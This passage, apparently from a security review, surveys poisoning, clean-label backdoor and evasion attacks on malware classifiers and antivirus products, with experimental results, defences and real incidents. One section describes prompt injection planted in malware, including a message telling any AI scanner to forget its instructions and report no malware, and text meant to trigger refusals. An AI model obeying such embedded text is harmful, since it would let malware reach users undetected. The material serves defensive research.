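The table extends this reasoning to harmless files.

| File added to the training data | Label | Likely effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malware disguised with harmless content | Malicious (true) | Catches more disguised malware, but may flag harmless programs with similar content |
| Malware disguised with harmless content | Benign (false) | Misses more disguised malware |
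| Harmless file with a mark chosen by the attacker | Benign (true) | Treats the mark as a sign of safety and misses malware that carries it |
| Harmless file altered to look malicious | Malicious (false) | Flags harmless programs with the same traits |

There is some evidence for each row of the table. Ceschin and colleagues' retrained classifier fits the first row, and the false alarms that Yang, Wang and colleagues caused by corrupting labels fit the last. The most useful file therefore depends on whether the attacker wants missed malware or false alarms. The small effects in Kozák and Jureček's poisoning experiments also fit the table, since their altered files apparently had true labels and shared no deliberate mark.

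### Altered malware with true and false labels

Košťál and Jureček varied the label systematically to learn how a classifier changes when its makers unknowingly train it on disguised malware mislabeled as benign. They measured harm as missed malware. They used decision trees with EMBER's features and two malware collections, one sorted into 17 families and the other into 14 types, such as trojans and spyware.

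For each collection, they trained 99 classifiers, combining nine proportions of altered malware in the training data (0.1% to 20%) with eleven proportions of that malware falsely labeled "benign" (0% to 100%). They tested each classifier on ordinary files and on altered malware kept out of training.

The classifier for the family collection passed 26.1% of the altered malware as benign when its training data contained no altered files. When altered malware, all of it mislabelled, made up 0.5% of the training data, the classifier passed 92.8%.

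Ordinary tests did not reveal that the classifier had begun to miss the altered malware, because the test files did not include any. The F1 score was 0.9960 both before and after the poisoning, and it stayed between 0.9890 and 0.9966 across all 99 classifiers. A company that checked a retrained classifier only on ordinary files would have no reason to withhold it from customers.

With true labels, the altered files made the classifier harder to evade. In the family collection, the evasion rate started at 26.1%. It fell at nearly every dose when no more than 10% of the altered files had false labels, and rose at every dose when 20% or more did. The type classifier started with a much higher evasion rate, 72.9%, and still improved when 20% of the altered files had false labels, and in some cases at 30%. One possible reason for the difference is that the family classifier already recognised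 most altered malware, so correctly labelled examples improved it less than the type classifier.

The 92.8% figure probably does not carry over to a commercial classifier. The family collection contains many similar files from few families, and the classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection, whereas the classifier trained on the type collection caught 87.7% of the malware in the family collection. Košťál and Jureček conclude that the family classifier overfit to a narrow set of files. A few hundred false labels may shift such a classifier much more easily than one trained on varied malware. The results on the type collection were in the same direction, but its high starting rate left less room for an increase.

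The altered files used for training and testing also came from the same generators, so the test measures how well the classifier recognises files altered in the same ways as those it was trained on. One generator, Pesidious, sometimes returned the same output for different inputs, which Košťál and Jureček discovered only after the poisoning experiment. Copies of a file in both the training and the test data would exaggerate the effect of its label. Košťál and Jureček consider the impact of the duplicates minor. That seems right for the family collection, where they counted 332 such outputs among tens of thousands, but it is less certain for the type collection, where they counted 2,143.

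Whether real altered malware would hurt or help a classifier depends on how often it is mislabelled. Under the common rule that about ten VirusTotal detections make a file malicious, the average file that Yang, Wang and colleagues disguised would still be labelled correctly and would tend to harden the classifier. A company that relied on a single model for its labels would be at greater risk. The older EMBER classifier judged 92.5% of the altered files in Košťál and Jureček's family collection benign, although many of those files were made to evade that very model. Their experiment also chose the mislabelled files at random. In practice, the mislabelled files would be the ones that looked most harmless, and these may affect training differently.

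### Earlier attacks

The first poisoning attack in this field targeted Malheur, a tool that groups malware by its behaviour and doesn't use benign or malicious training labels. Severi and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues (2014), who carried out the attack, with demonstrating that poisoning matters for malware analysis. A grouping tool learns from similarity alone, so an attacker needs only to add files that confuse the groups. Analysts then get a misleading picture of which programs belong together, but the attack doesn't make any particular malicious file look benign.

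Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, added altered Android malware to the training data of classifiers to make them miss malware. They did not try to cause false alarms, partly because, like Fleshman and colleagues, they assumed that no honest author wants a harmless app flagged. They simulated three attackers. The weakest knew nothing about the training data and added random features with false labels. A stronger one knew the features and altered public malware, also with false labels. The strongest could change almost every feature in the training data, until malicious and harmless apps looked nearly identical.

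The attack misled three published detectors, but the attackers had considerable control over the labels, which outsiders rarely have. Chen and colleagues' defence, KuafuDet, also targets the labels. It compares apps that the classifier has labelled benign with known malware and returns the suspiciously similar ones to the training data. This raised accuracy under attack by at least 15%.

Attacks that need no false labels also have a precedent outside malware classification. Severi and colleagues trace the idea to Newsome and colleagues, who studied systems that automatically generate signatures for worms, programs that spread by copying themselves. An attacker can give early worms a conspicuous feature unrelated to their purpose, so that the system relies on it, and then leave that feature out of later worms.

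### Harmless files that carry a backdoor

Severi and colleagues applied the same insight to harmless files. An attacker marks some harmless programs with a particular combination of values for several measured properties and lets the platforms collect them. Because the programs are harmless, they are correctly labeled "benign". If enough of them carry the mark, the retrained classifier treats it as a sign of safety. The attacker can then add the mark to malware so that the classifier misses it.

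Harmless files suit this attack because their true label is the one the attacker wants. Correctly labeled malware with the mark would teach the classifier to associate the mark with malware. Harmless software is also so varied that a few thousand unusual programs don't stand out.

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER's 600,000 training files. When the attacker could set any property, marking 1% of the files cut a decision-tree model's detection of marked malware to below 3%, counting only malware the model had recognised before. The false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, and accuracy on unmarked files hardly changed.

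However, an attacker can't freely set most of EMBER's 2,351 properties in a working file, and Severi and colleagues' tool could reliably change only 17. They built one mark from rare values of these properties and another from combinations already common in harmless software. They then applied a filter that removes unusual files from the training data. The table shows the results with 6,000 marked files, or 1% of the total.

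| Model | Values in the mark | Marked malware still detected | Marked files that the filter found | Marked malware detected after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Rare | 59% | 6,000 | 99% |
| Decision trees | Common in harmless software | 83% | 204 | 84% |
| Neural network | Rare | 41% | 6,000 | almost 100% |
| Neural network | Common in harmless software | 85% | 175 | 80% |

Common values were hard to find but helped only about one in six marked malicious files, and the more effective rare values were easy to find. The filter also discarded between 9,000 and 15,000 genuine harmless files, a few percent of the total, and worked only when applied to the most important properties. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines the same trade-off, focusing on the choice of values.

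The attack also worked on other file types. With marks in 1.5% of the training data, a PDF classifier detected 21% of marked malicious documents, and with marks in 2%, an Android classifier detected 43% of marked malware. To check that marked programs still worked, Severi and colleagues ran 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows programs in a sandbox for each model. Every harmless program they managed to mark stayed harmless, but only 61% to 66% of the marked malware still behaved maliciously. An attacker who writes both kinds of program could probably avoid much of this loss of function.

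### Protecting only one family

A backdoor that helps all malware changes the classifier a good deal, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a detection method called MNTD on classifiers poisoned with Severi and colleagues' best-hidden mark. MNTD trains a second classifier on thousands of clean and deliberately backdoored models to tell the two apart. It separated the poisoned classifiers from clean ones with an AUC of 91.9%.

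Yang, Chen and colleagues reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone's malware but their own. Their attack therefore tries to make the classifier miss malware from a single family. It searches for a mark that works only in combination with traits that the family's members share. They tested it on 149,534 Android apps, adding marks to about 100 harmless, correctly labelled apps, or 0.1% of the training data. The table gives the results for four of the ten families.

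| Family to be protected | Its marked malware passed as benign | Other malware with the same mark passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% |

F1 scores on ordinary apps barely changed, ranging from 0.923 to 0.928 compared with 0.926 for the clean classifier. The backdoor also evaded MNTD and three other defences. For Cussul the backdoor was hardly selective, but Yang, Chen and colleagues report that the leakage was still low enough to keep it hidden.

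These figures are for an attacker who altered lists of features and had all the training data and a model of the same design. When the attacker had a tenth of the data, the success rate was 95% for Mobisec, 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for a third family, Tencentprotect. Yang, Chen and colleagues also built the marks into working apps, using pieces of code from other harmless apps. The attack remained effective, but it was somewhat easier to detect because each piece of code also changed features that were not part of the mark.

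### Backdoors in networks that read raw bytes

D'Onghia and colleagues, who also tried to get malware past the classifier, compared poisoning with harmless and malicious files more directly. They added a simple mark made of random bytes to training files for MalConv and a second raw-byte network, AvastNet. When the marked training files were malware falsely labelled as harmless, the best attacks got 91% of marked malware past MalConv and 90% past AvastNet. With correctly labelled harmless files, the best results were 8.5% and 39.4%.

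The false label thus accounted for most of the difference. The two strongest attacks used marked files equal to 30% of the training data for the update, a share that would be hard to overlook, and lowered the networks' accuracy on clean files by 7.4 and 4.4 percentage points. A more cautious version avoided most of this loss and still got 79% and 82% of marked malware past the networks.

The harmless files carrying the mark probably failed to poison MalConv because random bytes that cause no strong response in its filters don't affect its verdict or its training. D'Onghia and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed bytes with a pattern of unusually strong responses in certain filters, which many different byte sequences can produce. When 32 correctly labelled harmless files out of 32,000 carried this mark, all 4,000 marked malicious files evaded MalConv.

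That attacker knew the network's weights. An attacker who knew only its design got 32% of marked malware through, with marks in 9% of the training data. An attacker who also knew a fifth of the original training data got 38% through, with marks in 3% of the training data. The perfect score is therefore a worst case, which might occur after a leak from the company.

These experiments also show a use for benign adversarial examples. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest choosing harmless carriers that the current classifier wrongly flags as malware. A company that wants to reduce false alarms is more likely to add such files to its training data, with the corrected label. These files also have more influence on training, because the algorithm adjusts a network more when its classification is wrong. The advantage was small in their test, where carriers without this property also led to a perfect backdoor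 but needed slightly more marked files.

*RAMP* (2026) builds its attack on this idea. Using only the outputs of a raw-byte detector, the attack alters harmless files until the detector is less confident that they are benign, then adds the mark. The files keep their true label, and the aim is again to make the detector miss malware. In this attack, a harmless file that looks malicious helps malware look harmless, so its role in poisoning has little to do with any false alarm it might cause on its own.

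### Removing a backdoor

Filtering the training data, as Severi and colleagues did, doesn't help a company that receives a finished model. The simplest alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the training with a small set of clean files. D'Onghia and colleagues found that this removed the backdoors based on random bytes. MNTD and another detection method, STRIP, did not reliably find the team's backdoors based on filter responses.

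Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, poisoned neural networks with Severi and colleagues' attack and with Jigsaw Puzzle, then fine-tuned them. Ordinary fine-tuning left more than 99% of marked Windows malware undetected. Their own method relies on the observation that marked files produce unusual activity inside a poisoned network. It trains a fresh network to imitate the poisoned network's internal statistics and treats the parts that change most as likely to contain the backdoor. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly updates those parts in the opposite direction from normal training.

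The abstract reports that this treatment lowers the attack's success rate from 100% to almost 0%, but the main results show a smaller reduction. On Windows files, 15% to 18% of marked malware still got through. On Android apps, 1% to 13% did, depending on how much of the training data carried the mark. Accuracy on clean Windows files fell from about 99% to 96.5%, so errors more than tripled. A company that found a real backdoor in its model might accept this, but few would treat every model as a precaution. Some simpler kinds of fine-tuning removed the Android backdoor almost completely at one level of poisoning and failed at others, so a good result at one level is weak evidence that a method works in general.

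The treatment adjusts parts of a neural network, so it would not apply to the decision trees that many malware classifiers use. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) proposes a defence that does not depend on the type of model and needs no separate clean dataset. The paper reports that the defence lowered attack success in several scenarios, with few false alarms.

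### Poisoning a classifier with a drift detector

Some companies pair a classifier with a drift detector, which looks for files that differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the files that differ most and correct their labels before the next retraining. A marked malicious file then has to pass as benign without differing too much from the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests attacks on the two systems together, in which the attacker wants malware to go undetected.

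The attacker knew a tenth of the initial training data and could only increase feature values, since lowering them might break a program. The attacker calculated one mark to make malware look benign, added it to harmless files and relied on those files being labelled correctly. In the main tests, analysts inspected the 500 strangest of the 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps from a later month.

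The attack nearly always succeeded against the classifier alone when the mark was large. But the same mark often worked without poisoning, as the table shows for marks calculated with a model similar to the victim's.

| Files | Size of the mark | Marked malware passed, no poisoning | Marked malware passed, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows | Largest | 100% | 100% |
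| Android | Smallest (50 properties) | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android | Largest (500 properties) | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The poisoned training sets contained 1,000 marked Windows files or 4,000 marked Android apps. Poisoning raised the attack's success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for small marks and by almost nothing for large ones. In one variant, which calculated the mark differently, poisoning reduced the success rate on Windows files. If a mark already looks benign to a clean classifier, a high success rate after poisoning is weak evidence that the poisoning worked.

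With some drift detectors in place, more marked files in the training data made the combined attack less successful. Those detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and tries to reconstruct the file from it. The compressed versions of harmless files cluster around a centre, and the detector treats a file as unusual if it is far from the centres of both classes. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that the network has to keep the marked files distinct from one another to reconstruct them, and there is little room near the harmless centre, so it learns to place them further away. Marked malware ends up there too, which makes analysts more likely to inspect it.

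The measurements support this explanation in some cases. For a small autoencoder and one way of calculating the mark, the average distance of marked malware from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the number of marked Windows files increased from 100 to 1,000. For a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly. The protection, which the detectors' designers did not intend, therefore depends on the detector's size and on the mark.

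The experiment also assumed that every new file added at retraining came from the attacker. In practice, ordinary files would arrive too and dilute the marked ones. This could weaken the backdoor in the classifier, but it could also leave the drift detector with fewer marked files to push away from the centre.

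## Observations of antivirus products and real incidents

An antivirus product combines signatures, learned models, online checks and monitoring of running programs, and its maker can change any of these overnight. Most laboratory classifiers have only one of these parts. Tests of real products show whether disguised malware gets past all the parts together, and incidents show what attackers have tried. Causes are harder to establish from either, because outsiders usually can't tell which part of a product failed and often don't know who was responsible.

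### The 2026 dataset on VirusTotal

Košťál and Jureček tested their altered malware on antivirus products as well as on classifiers. They ran several automatic tools on each malicious file and, in most cases, kept the version that an EMBER classifier scored as least suspicious. This produced 44,347 altered files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type. Of the malware that the EMBER classifier had originally detected, 98% in the first set and 92% in the second evaded it after being altered. The researchers then collected verdicts from VirusTotal, which ran 70 antivirus products at the time, and looked separately at ten products that the testing institute AV-TEST had rated highly in February 2026.

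Most of those ten products resisted the disguises well, though a few did noticeably worse. Files from most of the tools got past some of the other products on VirusTotal fairly consistently. Košťál and Jureček present these results as charts and don't name the products, so it isn't possible to say how much better the leading ones did on average.

Files tuned to evade the EMBER classifier transferred poorly to commercial products, especially the leading ones. Tools aimed at other models generally did better, including Pesidious and GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs, in the family collection. The researchers kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, which favours modifications that work against EMBER and may overstate the products' resistance to evasion. Košťál and Jureček suspect that this explains why the leading products lost so little detection on the type collection.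 Some individual tools had lowered certain products' detection much more.

Earlier results that they cite also suggest that training a tool against one model does little to help it evade antivirus products. The trained version of AMG, a tool that learns which changes to make to a file, got past commercial products on VirusTotal 2.31% of the time on average, while a version that picked changes at random did so 11.65% of the time. In one test of Gym-malware, the median number of products that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the trained version altered it, and to 16 after the random version did.

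Products are easier to evade when the attacker has something closer to the real target. MalwareTotal's developers report that their tool, which also learns which changes to make, had evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for GAMMA. The tool can also pack files. Košťál and Jureček had to replace its commercial packer with a free one, so their results don't test those rates directly. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a similar result from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, which tested its own online malware model. The researchers trained an imitation on the real model's verdicts and disguised malware to evade the imitation, and most of the disguised files also evaded the real model. The poor transfer from EMBER may therefore mean that EMBER poorly imitates current products, rather than that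 the products are hard to evade.

The newer classifier published with EMBER2024 was also much harder to evade. It detected 97.6% of the original malware in the family collection, compared with less than half for the older EMBER classifier, and the tools that attacked it directly had a low success rate. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their altered files still worked, but broken files tend to inflate evasion rates, so this is unlikely to explain why the better detectors were evaded less often.

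### Why VirusTotal may differ from a user's computer

Vendors may configure their products differently on VirusTotal than on customers' computers. Košťál and Jureček give the example of a scanner that lacks the online service for running suspicious files and watching what they do. A file that passes such a scanner could still be caught on a customer's computer, either by that service or when it starts to do harm. In Song and colleagues' tests, one product's online version detected all the ransomware that its local version had missed.

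A vendor might instead use stricter settings on VirusTotal than its customers would tolerate, since a false alarm there doesn't stop anyone from working. VirusTotal results would then overstate how much malware the product stops in practice and how readily it flags harmless files.

VirusTotal passes suspicious files on to security companies, so a file that evades most products on the day of an experiment may match their signatures a few weeks later. Companies also copy each other's detections, so 30 products flagging a file may reflect far fewer than 30 separate judgements.

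### Benign strings and Cylance's product

The clearest public case of benign content misleading a deployed product is from July 2019. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that it could get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network, by adding text from a video game to the files. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the firm reported that this worked on more than 83% of 384 malicious files, which included hacking tools and criminal malware. Skylight published the finding without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix, but withheld some details.

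BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem within days but disputed its extent. The company described it as a way around one component in certain circumstances, not the universal bypass that had been reported. By July 21 it had corrected its online scoring and promised an update for the software on customers' computers. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the researchers' success rate as about 85% and the company's figure as 50%. It doesn't describe the company's test, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The center concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

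Cylance added checks for tampering to the part of the product that reads files, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center doubted that this would be enough, arguing that attackers could almost certainly manipulate the remaining features. It based this view mainly on experience with image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder. The 2018 experiments that got malware past MalConv by adding bytes support its view, although those bytes were optimised. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* reported that the method still worked on the home edition.

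The product's design probably made the attack much easier. According to MITRE ATLAS, a second model could overrule the main one when the second judged a file favourably. The CERT Coordination Center links this unusual design to a whitelist, which recognises software known to be safe. In effect, a few benign traits could cancel any amount of malicious evidence, which cannot happen with a monotone classifier. Vendors use whitelists to prevent false alarms, but this one seems to have helped malware evade detection. The case shows that adding benign content can work against a commercial product, but a product without such an override might have resisted the same text. The warning describes researchers' tests, not attacks on customers.

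### Harmless files made to look malicious

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly tricking rival products into flagging harmless files. iTnews carried the report as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said the campaign lasted more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast, among others. They also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

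Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when someone manipulated its product into flagging files from the gaming platform Steam and two internet companies. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) called the allegations false. After Reuters published a second article later that month, citing emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) responded that the emails might not be genuine and blamed disgruntled former employees.

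The published evidence doesn't settle who was right. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the best-documented one. Boris Sharov, who ran Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he wasn't sure Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked other companies.

There is much better evidence that somebody carried out such attacks. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. After about six hours, he traced the problem to a copy of the legitimate file that someone had inserted bad code into. The company had classified the copy as malicious, and the genuine file was similar enough to be flagged too. Over the following months, his team found thousands of harmless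 files altered in the same way.

The abstract of a 2013 Virus Bulletin conference talk by Microsoft staff, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, describes what was probably the same incident. A day before the false alarms began, Microsoft's automated systems received hundreds of crafted clean files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. AVG's former chief technology officer reported waves of similar files, usually four waves a year for about four years, which stopped after the company added filters and improved its detection. Avast found altered copies of network drivers, and one of its executives suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense.

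These incidents did more damage than a benign adversarial example would do in an evasion attack, because the people harmed were running ordinary files that nobody had altered. The altered copy misled the system that produced detections, and that system then wrongly flagged the original as well. This makes the incidents a form of poisoning, like the attack on antivirus labels that Yang, Wang and colleagues tested in 2026. But the reference to detection patterns suggests that the detections came from automatically generated signatures, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how a learned classifier would behave.

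Two experiments show that false verdicts could spread easily between antivirus companies. In 2010 Kaspersky described a test in which it told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and as many as 14 other companies flagged them within a week and a half. The false label was enough, and the files didn't have to look malicious. iTnews reports that Kaspersky created the files, while KrebsOnSecurity attributes them to a German computer magazine. In the other experiment, Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and Sharov said that about half of all products flagged them a week later.

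Companies ran these small demonstrations to expose copying by competitors. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that deliberately caused false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had grown more careful with each other's verdicts. That may be true of the old methods, but in a 2026 experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, altered harmless files still misled many of the products on VirusTotal.

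### Rewritten ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS lists only a few incidents in which someone outside a laboratory seems to have poisoned a malware dataset. In one, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they had the same compilation time. The researchers concluded that someone had used an automatic code-rewriting tool to turn a single ransomware file into many variants.

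Most of the variants didn't run, but several vendors still classified them as the same ransomware family. MITRE ATLAS concludes that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise that family. This is plausible, but the entry gives no measurement of any model before or after the event and cites no published report. The AVID (2023) database repeats the account and credits McAfee, so it isn't independent confirmation. Nobody has identified the person responsible or the motive, and someone trying out the rewriting tool could have left the same evidence.

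The likely effect depends on what a classifier predicts. Rewritten ransomware labelled "malicious" would probably do little harm to a classifier that only separates malware from harmless software, and might even help it recognise similar rewriting. It could do more harm to one that assigns malware to families, because hundreds of copies of one program would make the family look larger and more uniform than it is. Analysts would also waste time on files that can't hurt anyone. In this respect, the incident is closer to the early attack on Malheur, a tool that groups malware by behaviour, than to a backdoor.

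### Text addressed to AI analysis tools

Some analysts now ask large language models to read suspicious code and explain what it does. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, by the software security company JFrog, explains the weakness this creates. A scanner gives the model its instructions followed by the file as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably tell where the instructions end. A malware author can therefore put sentences in the file that the model may mistake for instructions, which is known as prompt injection.

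Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a program that its author had named Skynet. It contained a message telling any AI model that read it to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the message. The program seemed unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the message. Both models are now old, so the test is weak evidence of how current models would respond.

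A second attempt turned up in a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package posed as an extension of a popular programming tool and contained a sentence saying that the code was legitimate. Koi Security's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* reports that nothing in the program used the sentence, and that the company's scanner, which looked for such messages, flagged the package because of it.

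The cases from June 2026 involved more active malware. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) names three sets of samples, Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades, that combined ordinary methods of delivering malware with text meant to mislead AI tools. The computer skips this text when it runs the program. Some malware authors instead tried to make AI tools stop before they reached the malicious code. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of spyware whose files begin with material an AI model is likely to refuse to discuss.

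According to that analysis, the trick can cause refusals or confusion in poorly designed systems that rely mainly on a language model, but signatures and behavioural rules still work. This is a judgement, not a measured success rate. In the two 2025 cases, the attempts failed against the tools that their discoverers used, but researchers would have been less likely to notice and report an attempt that evaded every scanner.

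Such text is best treated as a separate kind of alteration. Like added benign content, it never runs and leaves the working parts of the malicious file unchanged. But it isn't taken from harmless software or typical of it, since ordinary programs rarely contain text telling a scanner that they are safe. If it works, it does so because the model follows its instructions or accepts its claims, not because the file looks more like a harmless one. It also isn't optimised filler in the usual sense, because the malware writers seem to have written these messages by hand instead of computing bytes against a model's score.

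Text meant to cause a refusal fits the definition of a malware adversarial example even less well, because the model gives no verdict. The attack succeeds if the surrounding system lets unanswered files through, but if they go to a human analyst, the attacker gains little and may attract attention. If the classifier reads raw bytes or measures properties of the file, the text might change the score slightly, but its meaning would have no effect.

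### Malware that every product missed at first

EMBER2024 can be used to compare laboratory evasion with real evasion. Joyce and colleagues included a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files, about one for every 500 labelled files in the dataset. According to Košťál and Jureček, these files had initially escaped every antivirus product on VirusTotal. The classifier trained on the main dataset did much worse on them than on ordinary malware.

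Laboratory attacks tested on VirusTotal have evaded far fewer products than the challenge files did. On average, more than 20 products still flagged each file after GAMMA's additions or the extra imports of Dautartas and colleagues. Those experiments started with malware that many products already recognised and altered it to evade one model. Some of the challenge files may have been entirely new programs for which no vendor yet had a signature, so their makers may not have needed to mislead a learned classifier.

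The files may also have been packed, carefully rewritten, padded with harmless content, or unlike earlier malware. A count of detections can't separate these explanations. Researchers could learn more by comparing each file with an earlier, detected version, where one exists, to see what its author changed. If authors often added harmless content, the laboratory attacks that do the same would look more realistic. Experiments such as those with MalGuise and packing would be better guides to real evasion if most authors had rewritten or hidden the malicious code.

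The set is also selective, because the researchers chose files that products had missed and vendors later recognised. It leaves out malware that vendors never recognised. The drop in the classifier's detection rate is therefore not surprising, particularly since the classifier learned from labels that came from those same products. Even so, Košťál and Jureček's tools had little success against this classifier, while files from real malware authors often got past it. Resistance to the published attack tools is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch the malware that is hardest for products to detect.
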